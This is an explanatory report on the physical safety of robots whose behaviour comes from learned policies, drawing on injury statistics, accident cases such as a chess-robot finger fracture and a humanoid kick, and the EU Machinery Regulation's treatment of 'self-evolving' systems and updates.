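Several humanoids already have safety certificates. According to Robotics and Automation News, the Chinese company AiMOGA announced in September 2025 that its Mornine robot had received three from TÜV Rheinland. One covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, another covers radio equipment, and the third covers cybersecurity. A year later, TÜV Rheinland gave the AGIBOT A3 Ultra certificates for radio equipment and for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026).

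A buyer can't tell from these categories whether the robot may work beside people without a fence. A functional safety certificate might cover only an emergency stop button, or it might cover person detection and a controlled descent. Fraunhofer IPA wrote in October 2025, a month after the Mornine announcement, that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those of robot arms built for work near people.

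Digit has passed a field evaluation by a recognised American test laboratory, but Agility Robotics acknowledges in *Beyond the Hype* that such evaluations apply to a particular site. The company is trying to make Digit 5 work without barriers. Its goal is "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that "zero" humanoids were cooperatively safe. She distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same part at the same time. Certification for cooperative safety therefore wouldn't qualify Digit 5 for handovers with people.

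The robot detects people with software running on NVIDIA's IGX Thor. Agility is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory check its safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA also supplies the computer, so an outside body has to issue the final certificate. A further layer from FORT Robotics includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

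Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes average cleverness from worst-case safety in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). A buyer can apply this distinction to a certificate by asking which safety functions it lists, at what Performance Level, and under what floor, lighting and load conditions. The buyer should also ask whether the person detector and the balance controller are inside the certified part of the system, and which version of each the assessor examined.

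## What incident records show

Accident records are the obvious place to check whether robots with learned objectives injure more people than programmed ones. In 1979, an arm that retrieved parts in an American car factory struck and killed a worker, then kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the body. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this as the country's first robot-related death. Researchers have since counted deaths and injuries in several countries, but they have had to use records that were not set up to track robots, let alone robots with learned objectives.

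### How many people robots injure

Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 such deaths over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year, with no clear trend.

Other counts differ widely. In 2017 NIOSH put the number of deaths at 61 for 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne later counted 41 over a period two years longer, but believes that figure is too low. *Taking control*, a report on robots and risk, gives 27 deaths for 1984 to 2017, among 38 accidents reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). There is no agreed definition of a robot, and the coding system for workplace injuries had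 no separate code for one, so each total depends on the search terms and the judgement of the person reading the records.

Three studies cover either serious injuries alone or injuries and deaths together. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that American employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search of insurance claims in one state, in which three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) combines South Korean government statistics with accident investigations.

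| Study | What it counts | Years | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths at work, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Accidents with severe injuries, United States | 2015–2022 | 77 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 |
| Lee, Shin and Lim | Accidents that injured operators, South Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 |

Ohio alone averaged 54 claims a year, while Sanders and colleagues found about ten accidents a year in the federal reports. The main reason for the difference is that an injury has to be more severe to enter the federal reports. According to OSHA, employers report an injury only if it leads to an amputation, a stay in hospital or the loss of an eye. In Ohio, 85 per cent of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Contact within the force limits for collaborative applications should cause pain at worst, so it would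 hardly ever appear in the federal reports, even if it happened every day.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk of working near a robot halved.

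### Maintenance, fences and mobile robots

People often get hurt when the robot isn't doing its normal job. Layne found that 24 of the 41 descriptions mentioned maintenance. Of the 17 that specified the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In South Korea, 43 per cent of accidents happened during maintenance and 11 per cent during installation or preparation. The other 46 per cent happened during operation, but mostly in abnormal situations, such as a worker removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. An older OSHA manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan with a similar pattern.

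This pattern matters for learned policies, although none of these studies identified a robot running one, because a policy that fails more often than a program will bring people into the danger zone more often. If the handover arm moves 300 parts an hour and one attempt in 10,000 ends in a jam that a worker has to clear by hand, someone reaches into the cell about every 33 hours. If a learned policy jams once in 1,000 attempts, someone reaches in every 3.3 hours. Even with identical speed and force limits, the worker is exposed ten times as often to the situation in which many of the recorded deaths occurred. Cutting the power and locking it off before entry protects the worker in either case, provided that people still do it when it is needed several times a shift.

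The records are much less informative about fences. Ten of the 41 descriptions of deaths mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. Suresh and colleagues classed 14 per cent of the Ohio robots as caged and 31 per cent as uncaged, and couldn't tell for the other 55 per cent. The share of caged robots could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent. Even knowing that a robot was caged doesn't establish whether the worker was outside the cage, had opened the gate, or was inside with the gate shut.

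Mobile robots account for 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study (17 per cent), 23 of the 77 severe accidents (30 per cent) and 64 of the 1,076 claims (6 per cent). These shares cover different years and degrees of harm, and none of the studies gives a rate per mobile robot in use. Sanders and colleagues found that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. They call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, which a scanner covering only one horizontal plane can't do.

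Head injuries are common enough to justify integrators' efforts to prevent head contact. In the South Korean data, 90 of the 369 accidents (24 per cent) injured the head or face, second only to hands and fingers at 31 per cent.

### How many injuries involved collaborative applications

Suresh and colleagues classed 76 per cent of the Ohio claims as "collaborative". The reviewers used that label for work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, based on descriptions of one to three sentences. The claims also start in 2001, long before ISO's 2016 specification. According to *Taking control*, robots designed to work near people made up only about 3 per cent of those installed in 2015, and one interviewee said there were too few for accident statistics. Most of the Ohio claims therefore can't have involved an arm with monitored separation or force limits, so the 76 per cent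 figure doesn't show that robots working without fences cause most injuries.

Layne gives no number for collaborative robots but judges that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial ones. The number of people injured in collaborative applications, as the 2025 standard defines them, is unknown. It is probably small because few such applications existed when the researchers collected their data, so we can't infer much from it about how safe they are.

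Many injuries in the Ohio data happened without a robot hitting anyone. Overexertion, such as from lifting or repeatedly loading parts, made up 21 per cent of the claims, and falls, slips and trips another 11 per cent. A worker who strains their back keeping up with a fast handover robot would be counted under overexertion, so a search for collisions alone would miss this kind of harm from learned objectives.

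### The European study of high-risk machinery

The European Commission has hired the research company CSIL to study accidents with high-risk machinery. According to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held on 27 April, CSIL is collecting accident and labour-market data, turning them into risk indicators, estimating the economic impact, and sorting types of machinery by how their risks are changing. It uses figures from member states, European statistics on workplace accidents and industrial production, and the EU's labour force survey. It also interviewed stakeholders and sent questionnaires to manufacturers and the bodies that assess machines.

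CSIL had much the same problems as the American researchers. National data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and countries reported accidents differently. CSIL tried to make the figures comparable and filled gaps from other datasets. The Commission also wanted to include accidents outside work and tried to use the European Injury Database, but its structure was incompatible with the other data. This is a serious gap for robots in shops, homes and public shows, where the people injured are often not employees.

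At the meeting, stakeholders and member states asked for the root cause of each accident, especially whether the machine was at fault. That would be an improvement, but a robot with a badly chosen objective can injure someone even when every part of it works as designed. The Commission planned to present the report at the group's next meeting, provisionally set for 22 October 2026. The minutes contain no results and no plan to distinguish learned from programmed control. Production and employment figures could at least help CSIL estimate accident rates for whole categories of machinery.

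### Workers inside the cell

Descriptions of individual accidents can show what failed, but often only in outline. OSHA's account of one 2019 case, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, is only a few sentences long. An employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the employee, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines.

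An interlock normally keeps a machine from running while its door is open. Here the door was shut with a person inside, so the interlock would not have stopped the arm. Locking off the power would have prevented the injury. The account leaves out whether anyone had tried to lock it off, what restarted the arm, and what kind of program the arm ran. An investigator would need all three to judge whether the fault lay with the guarding, the procedure or the task software.

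Layne describes similar deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated. One worker was standing on top of a robot, looking for tools, when an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed the worker. The robot still had power in each investigated case. A limit on production speed would have done little to prevent the forklift death, since a slow vehicle can still crush someone if it keeps pushing.

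In November 2023, a robot killed a man at a produce-sorting centre in South Korea. According to press reports at the time, he worked for a robotics company and was checking the sensors of an arm that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Police suspected that it had misidentified him as a box.

The arm's sensing failed in this case, but the work was also arranged so that a person could stand within reach of the arm while it was powered. The reports don't establish whether the arm recognised boxes with a trained network or a simple sensor, or which safety functions were active. Nothing in them suggests a learned reward. A light curtain or gate switch that stopped the arm whenever anything entered the cell would probably have saved the technician, because it doesn't need to tell a person from a box. If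 the inspection required a moving arm, he could have held an enabling switch that stopped it on release. A force limit might also have helped, since ISO's clamping limit for the chest is far below the force needed to crush someone.

### A chess robot and a kicking humanoid

In July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a chess tournament in Moscow. The arm had just taken one of his pieces. He reached in to make his move before the arm had finished, and the gripper closed on his finger and held it until adults freed him. Russian chess officials said he had broken the safety rules by not waiting.

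The robot's task logic evidently relied on players taking turns, and nothing stopped the gripper when a finger was in the way. The chess program may well have learned to play from data, but it only chooses the move. The press reports don't indicate that the arm's motion or grip was learned, and they don't mention a safety envelope. A gripper with a low force limit that opened when it met unexpected resistance would probably have prevented the boy's fracture. A speed limit on the arm would not have, because the gripper caused the injury. ISO's contact limits are meant for working adults, so they wouldn't have been a reliable guide for a child.

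Humanoids have also hurt children at public shows in China. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang when a kindergarten boy leaned in close. A spinning kick hit him in the stomach, but he was reportedly not seriously injured. Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*.

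Lim describes such performances as programmed moves, so the choice of a kick was probably not learned. A trained controller may have kept the robot balanced during the kick, but neither article reports whether one did. Neither mentions any function that would have stopped the robot when someone came near. A barrier or monitored zone wide enough for the robot's reach and stopping time would have prevented the injury, although the organisers would have needed a way to stop the robot mid-spin on one leg without it falling onto the audience.

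Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 N but doesn't explain how it was measured. That is less than half of ISO's 220 N limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen, but experts cited in the article warned that such a blow could injure a small child's internal organs. The figure also looks low, because Fraunhofer IPA measured higher forces from a G1 even when it struck with its hand. Whether or not the figure is accurate, an integrator shouldn't treat the adult limit as safe for a child.

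Lim also mentions a G1 whose swinging arm injured a child during a dance in Shanxi in March 2026, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. Faulty navigation, poor balance or an operator's mistake might have caused the second accident, but nobody outside the event can tell which without the robot's logs.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

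Gruendel claims to have warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door, The Rundown Robotics reports. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would refute the allegations in court, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*. He is asking for damages and a jury trial. The news reports date from the start of the case, when no court had ruled on the claims.

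Even if the refrigerator incident happened as alleged, it reveals little about learned objectives, because the coverage doesn't identify what was controlling the robot or which limits were active. Mild steel starts to deform permanently at roughly 250 N/mm², so the damage would imply a pressure more than 100 times the 1.9 N/mm² that ISO allows when clamping the back of a hand. But a hard corner touching the door over half a square millimetre would reach that pressure with a force of 125 N, which is less than the clamping limit for a hand. A force limit alone might therefore not have prevented the gash, or a similar injury to a person. The robot's force and position data, if Figure kept them, could show whether the force was large or the contact area was small.

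### What the records leave out

No learned reward is known to have caused any of the accidents above, but this is weak evidence that learned rewards are safe. The study of deaths ends in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, so they mostly predate the large robot policies of the past few years. If a learned policy had been involved, it would probably not appear in the records.

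Claims Journal (2019) quotes NIOSH as warning that the lack of standard codes makes it hard to know how often robots injure people. To find cases involving robots, investigators in Washington state search injury data for keywords and rely on reports from field inspectors, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Layne reported that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These would make counting easier but wouldn't show whether a robot was running a trained policy or a script.

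Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. This would help with hardware faults, such as a brake that wears out early. It isn't enough for learned behaviour, because two identical arms can run different policies, and a single arm's policy can change every week. An investigator also needs to know the version of the policy and the version of the reward function that trained it.

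Investigators can also miss a bad objective because of how they classify causes. Lee, Shin and Lim attribute 237 of the 369 South Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including entering dangerous places. Suppose a worker reaches for a part where the handover arm has always offered it, but a retrained policy now swings the arm through that spot. An investigator who sees only a hand in the arm's path could record unsafe behaviour by the worker. Nobody would discover the change in the robot without comparing the old and new policies.

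None of the four studies counts near misses or the hours people spent close to a robot. Injury counts without those hours can't show which kind of robot is more dangerous. For example, if learned robots caused 5 injuries and programmed ones caused 50, but people spent 100 times as many hours near the programmed ones, the learned robots would have caused ten times as many injuries per hour.

### What would settle the question

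To find out whether learned objectives raise injury rates, researchers would have to compare injuries per hour that people spend within reach of robots with learned objectives and robots with programmed ones. The arms, tasks and safety limits would have to match, because otherwise a higher rate might only mean that owners use learned policies for work that brings people closer. A company with many identical robot cells could run the fairest test by switching between a programmed and a learned controller in random order while keeping the safety limits the same.

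Such a test would take a long time. Suppose programmed arms injure one person per million hours of exposure, and learned policies double that rate. With equal exposure to both, learned policies would account for two thirds of the injuries instead of half. Researchers would need about 68 injuries, or about 23 million hours of exposure to each kind of robot, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a thousand arms of each kind, each with someone in reach for 2,000 hours a year, that would take more than 11 years. Researchers could detect a tenfold increase after roughly a million hours for each kind, or about six months.

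For each injury, the employer or investigator would have to record at least:

- the robot's model, tool and task
- whether an engineer programmed the motion or a policy produced it, with the versions of the policy and reward
- whether the policy could still change after installation
- the safety limits in force, which the checksum that ISO now requires can help to confirm
- the robot's commands, speed and position in the seconds before the injury
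- what the person was doing, and whether any safeguard was open, muted or switched off

Researchers could get earlier answers by counting events that happen more often than injuries, such as protective stops, light contacts, dropped parts and jams that someone has to clear by hand. A robot's controls can log many of these automatically, and a few weeks of data from matched cells might be enough to compare two policies. But a policy that triggers many stops may injure nobody if the stops work, and a policy may drop parts on people's feet without triggering a stop. Researchers would therefore have to check which events predict injuries before using them in place of injury counts.

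## Legal approval of robots with learned behaviour

Legislators have had to regulate learned behaviour before accident records could show how much harm it causes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires outside assessment for some uses of machine learning. A robot's need for this assessment depends on whether the learned part protects people and on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the legislators did not define.

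### The route to a CE marking

A company that sells a robot cell in the EU under its own name, or builds one for its own use, is legally the cell's manufacturer. The integrator is usually the manufacturer of the handover cell. The manufacturer assesses the risks and designs the cell to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. It also compiles the technical documentation, carries out or arranges a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The arm alone is partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation instead.

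An integrator can't avoid these duties by delivering the cell without its policy, because the legal definition of machinery includes an assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023, as adopted) explains this and suggests that the conformity assessment has to take the missing software into account.

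Annex I determines who carries out the assessment. It doesn't list industrial robots, so their manufacturers assess them alone. Manufacturers of products in Part B, such as circular saws and sensors that detect people, can do the same only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. These are European standards that create a legal presumption of conformity once the Commission has published their references. Products in Part A must always be assessed with a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state. It can examine a sample of the product, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or check a single machine.

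Part A has two entries on machine learning. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, but only the systems need outside assessment. The table applies these rules to the handover cell and to a learned detector that locates workers' heads.

| Product | Entry in Annex I | Who assesses it |
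|---|---|---|
| Cell with a learned policy and conventional safety controls | None | The manufacturer |
| Laser scanner sold separately | Part B, point 15 | Its maker, if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Learned head detector sold separately to stop the arm | Part A, point 5, if it is "self-evolving" | A notified body |
| The same detector developed by the integrator as part of the cell | Part A, point 6, if it is "self-evolving" | A notified body, for the detector only |

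Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but they don't cover the new requirements. The European Commission told its machinery experts in April 2026 that makers can add a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cyber-safety or both.

### Why a learned policy can avoid outside assessment

Both entries apply only where machine learning ensures a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that serves a protective measure. The handover policy moves parts, and the speed monitor protects the worker if the policy commands a dangerous speed, so the integrator can assess the cell without a notified body.

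In recital 54, the European Union justifies outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems by arguing that they may increase the probability and severity of harm because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. This reasoning also applies to a policy trained on workers' preferences, which depends on data and follows rules nobody can read. The legislators nevertheless required outside assessment only for systems that perform safety functions, which is reasonable as long as other measures control everything dangerous the policy might do.

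An integrator loses this exemption by relying on the policy for protection. Suppose the integrator writes in the risk assessment that parts won't fall on workers' feet because the policy has learned to wait for a firm grip. Waiting is then a protective measure, so the policy performs a safety function. If the policy also counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. The integrator could instead fit a conventional sensor that blocks the release, so that workers' safety doesn't depend on the policy, even if it still waits for a firm grip.

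The rule therefore gives integrators a financial reason to choose conventional safeguards, which are also easier to prove reliable. But if the integrator overlooks a harm, such as the early release, the risk assessment will include no safety function for it, and no outside body will check what the integrator missed.

### What Annex III requires of the risk assessment

The essential requirements in Annex III apply to the whole cell, whoever assesses it. They cover several harms that can occur even when the robot stays within every speed and force limit. Control systems must prevent hazardous situations, particularly the fall of any piece the machine holds, such as a part the gripper releases too early. Designers must reduce fatigue and stress, taking into account the principle of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", so an arm that hurries the worker raises a legal issue as well as an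 ergonomic one. They must also adapt protection against moving parts to people who share a space with the machine, and this protection must address the psychological stress that working with it may cause.

The rule on sharp edges is less helpful because it covers accessible parts of the machine, while the worker's hand grips the workpiece. The integrator must still consider whether the workpiece could cut the worker, under the general duty to identify hazards, but no specific requirement in Annex III would prompt them to do so.

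None of these requirements depends on how the robot acquired its behaviour. A further group applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. They don't have to perform a safety function, so the group could include the handover policy:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
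- The controls must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do.

Position limits can keep a robot within its defined movement space, but whether it stays within its defined task depends on how the manufacturer words the definition. An arm that presents a bracket edge first goes beyond its task only if the definition includes the part's orientation. The legislators left that level of detail to the manufacturer.

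Annex III also requires the machine's controls to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. This would capture why the safety controller stopped the arm, but not necessarily why the policy had moved it towards the worker. A separate log of uploaded safety software versions must remain available for five years. An ordinary policy isn't safety software, so this log may omit it. The rules against corruption partly fill that gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software. Makers have to provide these records only to show conformity, and only when an authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker can't demand them under this rule.

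Harmonised standards don't yet provide a complete method for meeting these requirements. By April 2026, the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 machinery standards and planned to restrict the legal effect of some where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. Compliance with a robot standard may therefore create a presumption of conformity for the speed monitor but not for learned behaviour. Manufacturers may use other technical solutions if they demonstrate in the technical documentation that these meet the requirements.

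### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Developers freeze most learned components before installation, so points 5 and 6 will apply to very few products if "self-evolving" includes only systems that keep learning after installation.

Intertek (2025), an international testing company, favours the wide reading. It takes the term to cover whatever a system can do as a result of learning, regardless of when it learned it, including networks with fixed parameters and policies frozen after reinforcement learning. Its main argument is that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the learning process and remains after training ends.

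TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) supports the narrow reading and finds that fully trained systems fall outside the Machinery Regulation's AI rules. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, presented this exclusion as a gap and as a reason to keep machinery under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Testing companies could gain work from both Intertek's interpretation and the AI Act's coverage of machinery, so neither organisation is neutral.

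The legal text contains evidence for both readings. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, since a frozen network no longer changes. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the evolution of its behaviour over its lifecycle. Recital 12 describes machines that can learn to perform new actions, which also suggests learning during operation.

On the other hand, recital 54 gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and freezing a network removes neither. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, because its developers trained it instead of programming its responses.

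Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery makers' association VDMA, treats the wording of recital 55 as one end of a scale with many gradations. For example, a robot's policy might stay fixed for a month, until the supplier replaces it with a version trained on that month's recordings. The robot's behaviour would then evolve from one version to the next, even though each version is fixed.

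The wording alone seems to favour the narrow reading somewhat, but that reading would have an odd result. An integrator could develop a frozen network to keep the arm away from workers' heads, build it into the cell and assess it without a notified body, while the maker of a separately sold laser scanner would need one unless harmonised standards covered the whole product. A network that nobody can fully explain would then receive less outside scrutiny than a scanner that engineers understand well. This makes it more plausible that the legislators intended the wide reading.

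The official guide to the Machinery Regulation may settle the Commission's position. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering protection against corruption, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. As of 11 November, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, but the Commission still expected to publish the guide before the end of the year.

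Even an approved chapter won't be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts in April, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text, whatever the guide recommended. The same applies to the term "self-evolving". Until a court rules or the legislators amend the text, an integrator whose frozen network performs a safety function would be wise to involve a notified body. This may mean paying for an assessment that is unnecessary under the narrow reading, but it avoids the risk of putting into service a machine that is unlawful under the wide one.

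### Why machinery left most of the AI Act

The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects which AI rules apply. The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. As Gorenflos López explains, AI used in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside assessment of the product. For a learned detector in a robot cell, that requirement usually comes from Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. If a frozen detector isn't self-evolving, it may be exempt from both the outside assessment and the rules for high-risk AI.

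The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. For products in Section B, the AI Act still defines which systems are high-risk, but its technical requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a legal measure it adopts on its own unless Parliament or the member states object.

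These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission must also include quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. In September 2025, Gorenflos López expected most of the AI Act standards to arrive in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, at least a year later than planned.

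TÜV AI.Lab had argued against taking products out of the AI Act while the law was still under negotiation. It examined 12 EU product laws and found specific AI requirements in only one, the Machinery Regulation, which covered only a few aspects. The move would therefore remove rules on data, transparency and human oversight without replacing them. TÜV AI.Lab expected a gap of five to ten years even if legislators began writing new rules immediately, and objected that Parliament's proposal didn't oblige anyone to write them.

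In recital 42, the European Union justifies the change on the grounds that the two laws overlap and the rules for machinery need to be simplified. It promises a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need two assessments, one of an AI safety component under the AI Act and then one of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

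The final law addresses much of TÜV AI.Lab's objection because it moves only machinery and requires the Commission to act by a set date. The wait for machinery is also no longer than under the AI Act, because the same law postponed that Act's rules for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. But if the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's technical requirements won't apply to machinery in the meantime. According to EUROGIP, the effect will also depend on what the delegated acts contain.

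The narrow reading of "self-evolving" would weaken the new rules, because the Commission would be writing detailed requirements for safety components that continue to learn while they protect people, and hardly any do. This is another reason to doubt that the legislators intended the narrow reading, although they could have defined the term in 2026 and didn't.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The legislators explain that this excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. The handover policy fits that description well. However, the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, and a policy that could injure someone by dropping a part could meet that test. Even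 then, the policy wouldn't be high-risk, because the cell as a whole doesn't need an outside assessment.

### When an update requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the machine at the time of sale or first use, but developers may retrain a policy many times after that. The European Union requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change has to meet all four of these conditions:

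1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either a guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

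Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including the risk assessment, documentation and declaration. A private person who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt. Rewards and network weights aren't part of the definition, so whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends on what it does. Three updates to the handover robot show how the conditions apply.

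The integrator planned from the start to retrain the policy every month on new recordings, with the same reward. The original risk assessment lists tests for each version, which measure things such as the height of the part at release and how often the arm reaches its speed limit. Deploying a version that passes is a planned change and therefore not a substantial modification.

Under the European Union's recital 32, the risk assessment should address software updates that are foreseen at the time of sale. An integrator who writes only that "the policy may change", without considering what an update could do, will have difficulty arguing that the update was foreseen. If a planned update makes the cell unsafe, the integrator must correct the fault, even though the update wasn't a substantial modification.

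The factory's engineers change the reward to favour quicker handovers, which the integrator hadn't planned. After retraining, the arm sometimes lets go before the worker has a firm grip. If the engineers can reduce the risk by putting a tray under the handover point, the safety controls don't change and the new reward isn't a substantial modification. If they instead need a grip sensor that blocks the release through the safety controller, the new reward is a substantial modification and the factory becomes the manufacturer. The factory can still assess the cell without a notified body if the sensor is conventional.

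An outside supplier sends a remote software update that raises the limit on the gripper's height, so that the arm can serve taller workers. The arm is now more likely to come into contact with a worker's head. To compensate, the update uses an existing camera and a frozen neural network to detect heads and signal the safety controller to stop the arm. The manufacturer hadn't planned any of this, so the update is a substantial modification. Under the wide reading of "self-evolving", a notified body must also assess the cell, because a learned system now performs a safety function.

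| Update | Planned? | Higher risk? | Change to safety controls needed? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that passes the planned tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| New reward, with a tray added | No | Yes | No | No |
| New reward, with a safety-rated grip sensor added | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote update with a higher limit and a head detector | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

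The two rows for the new reward begin with the same software and the same danger, and their legal status differs only because the remedies differ. Basing legal status on the remedy suits conventional machinery reasonably well, since a dangerous change to a press will often need a new guard connected to its controls. It suits learned policies less well, because a new reward could make the arm hurry the worker, and the factory could correct that with a timer in the ordinary software, again without a substantial modification.

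Other law partly covers such cases. Under the EU's directive on work equipment, employers must keep machines safe throughout their use, and a competent person must inspect them after modifications that could make them unsafe. The factory therefore can't ignore a more dangerous policy, even when product law requires no new declaration. But the inspection covers only that employer's equipment, and it doesn't oblige the supplier to examine the same update at other factories.

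It may also be unclear who is responsible for the remote update. The new duties fall on the person who "carries out" the modification, which could be the supplier who sent the software, the factory that approved its installation, or both. An integrator can reduce the uncertainty by blocking updates from anyone else and preventing remote software from changing the safety settings.

### The United States and Japan

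The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for machinery. No federal agency approves industrial robots before they are sold, although workplace rules generally require electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised testing laboratory. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and regulates the employers who use them.

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that workers were exposed to such a hazard, that the employer or the industry recognised it, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and locking off power also apply.

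ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American edition of the robot standard, is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to control it. The standard is good evidence for the risk of a crushed hand, which it covers in detail. Its use is less certain for dangerous behaviour that a policy learned in recent retraining, because the employer could argue that nobody had recognised the hazard. Worker complaints or logs showing many protective stops would weaken that argument.

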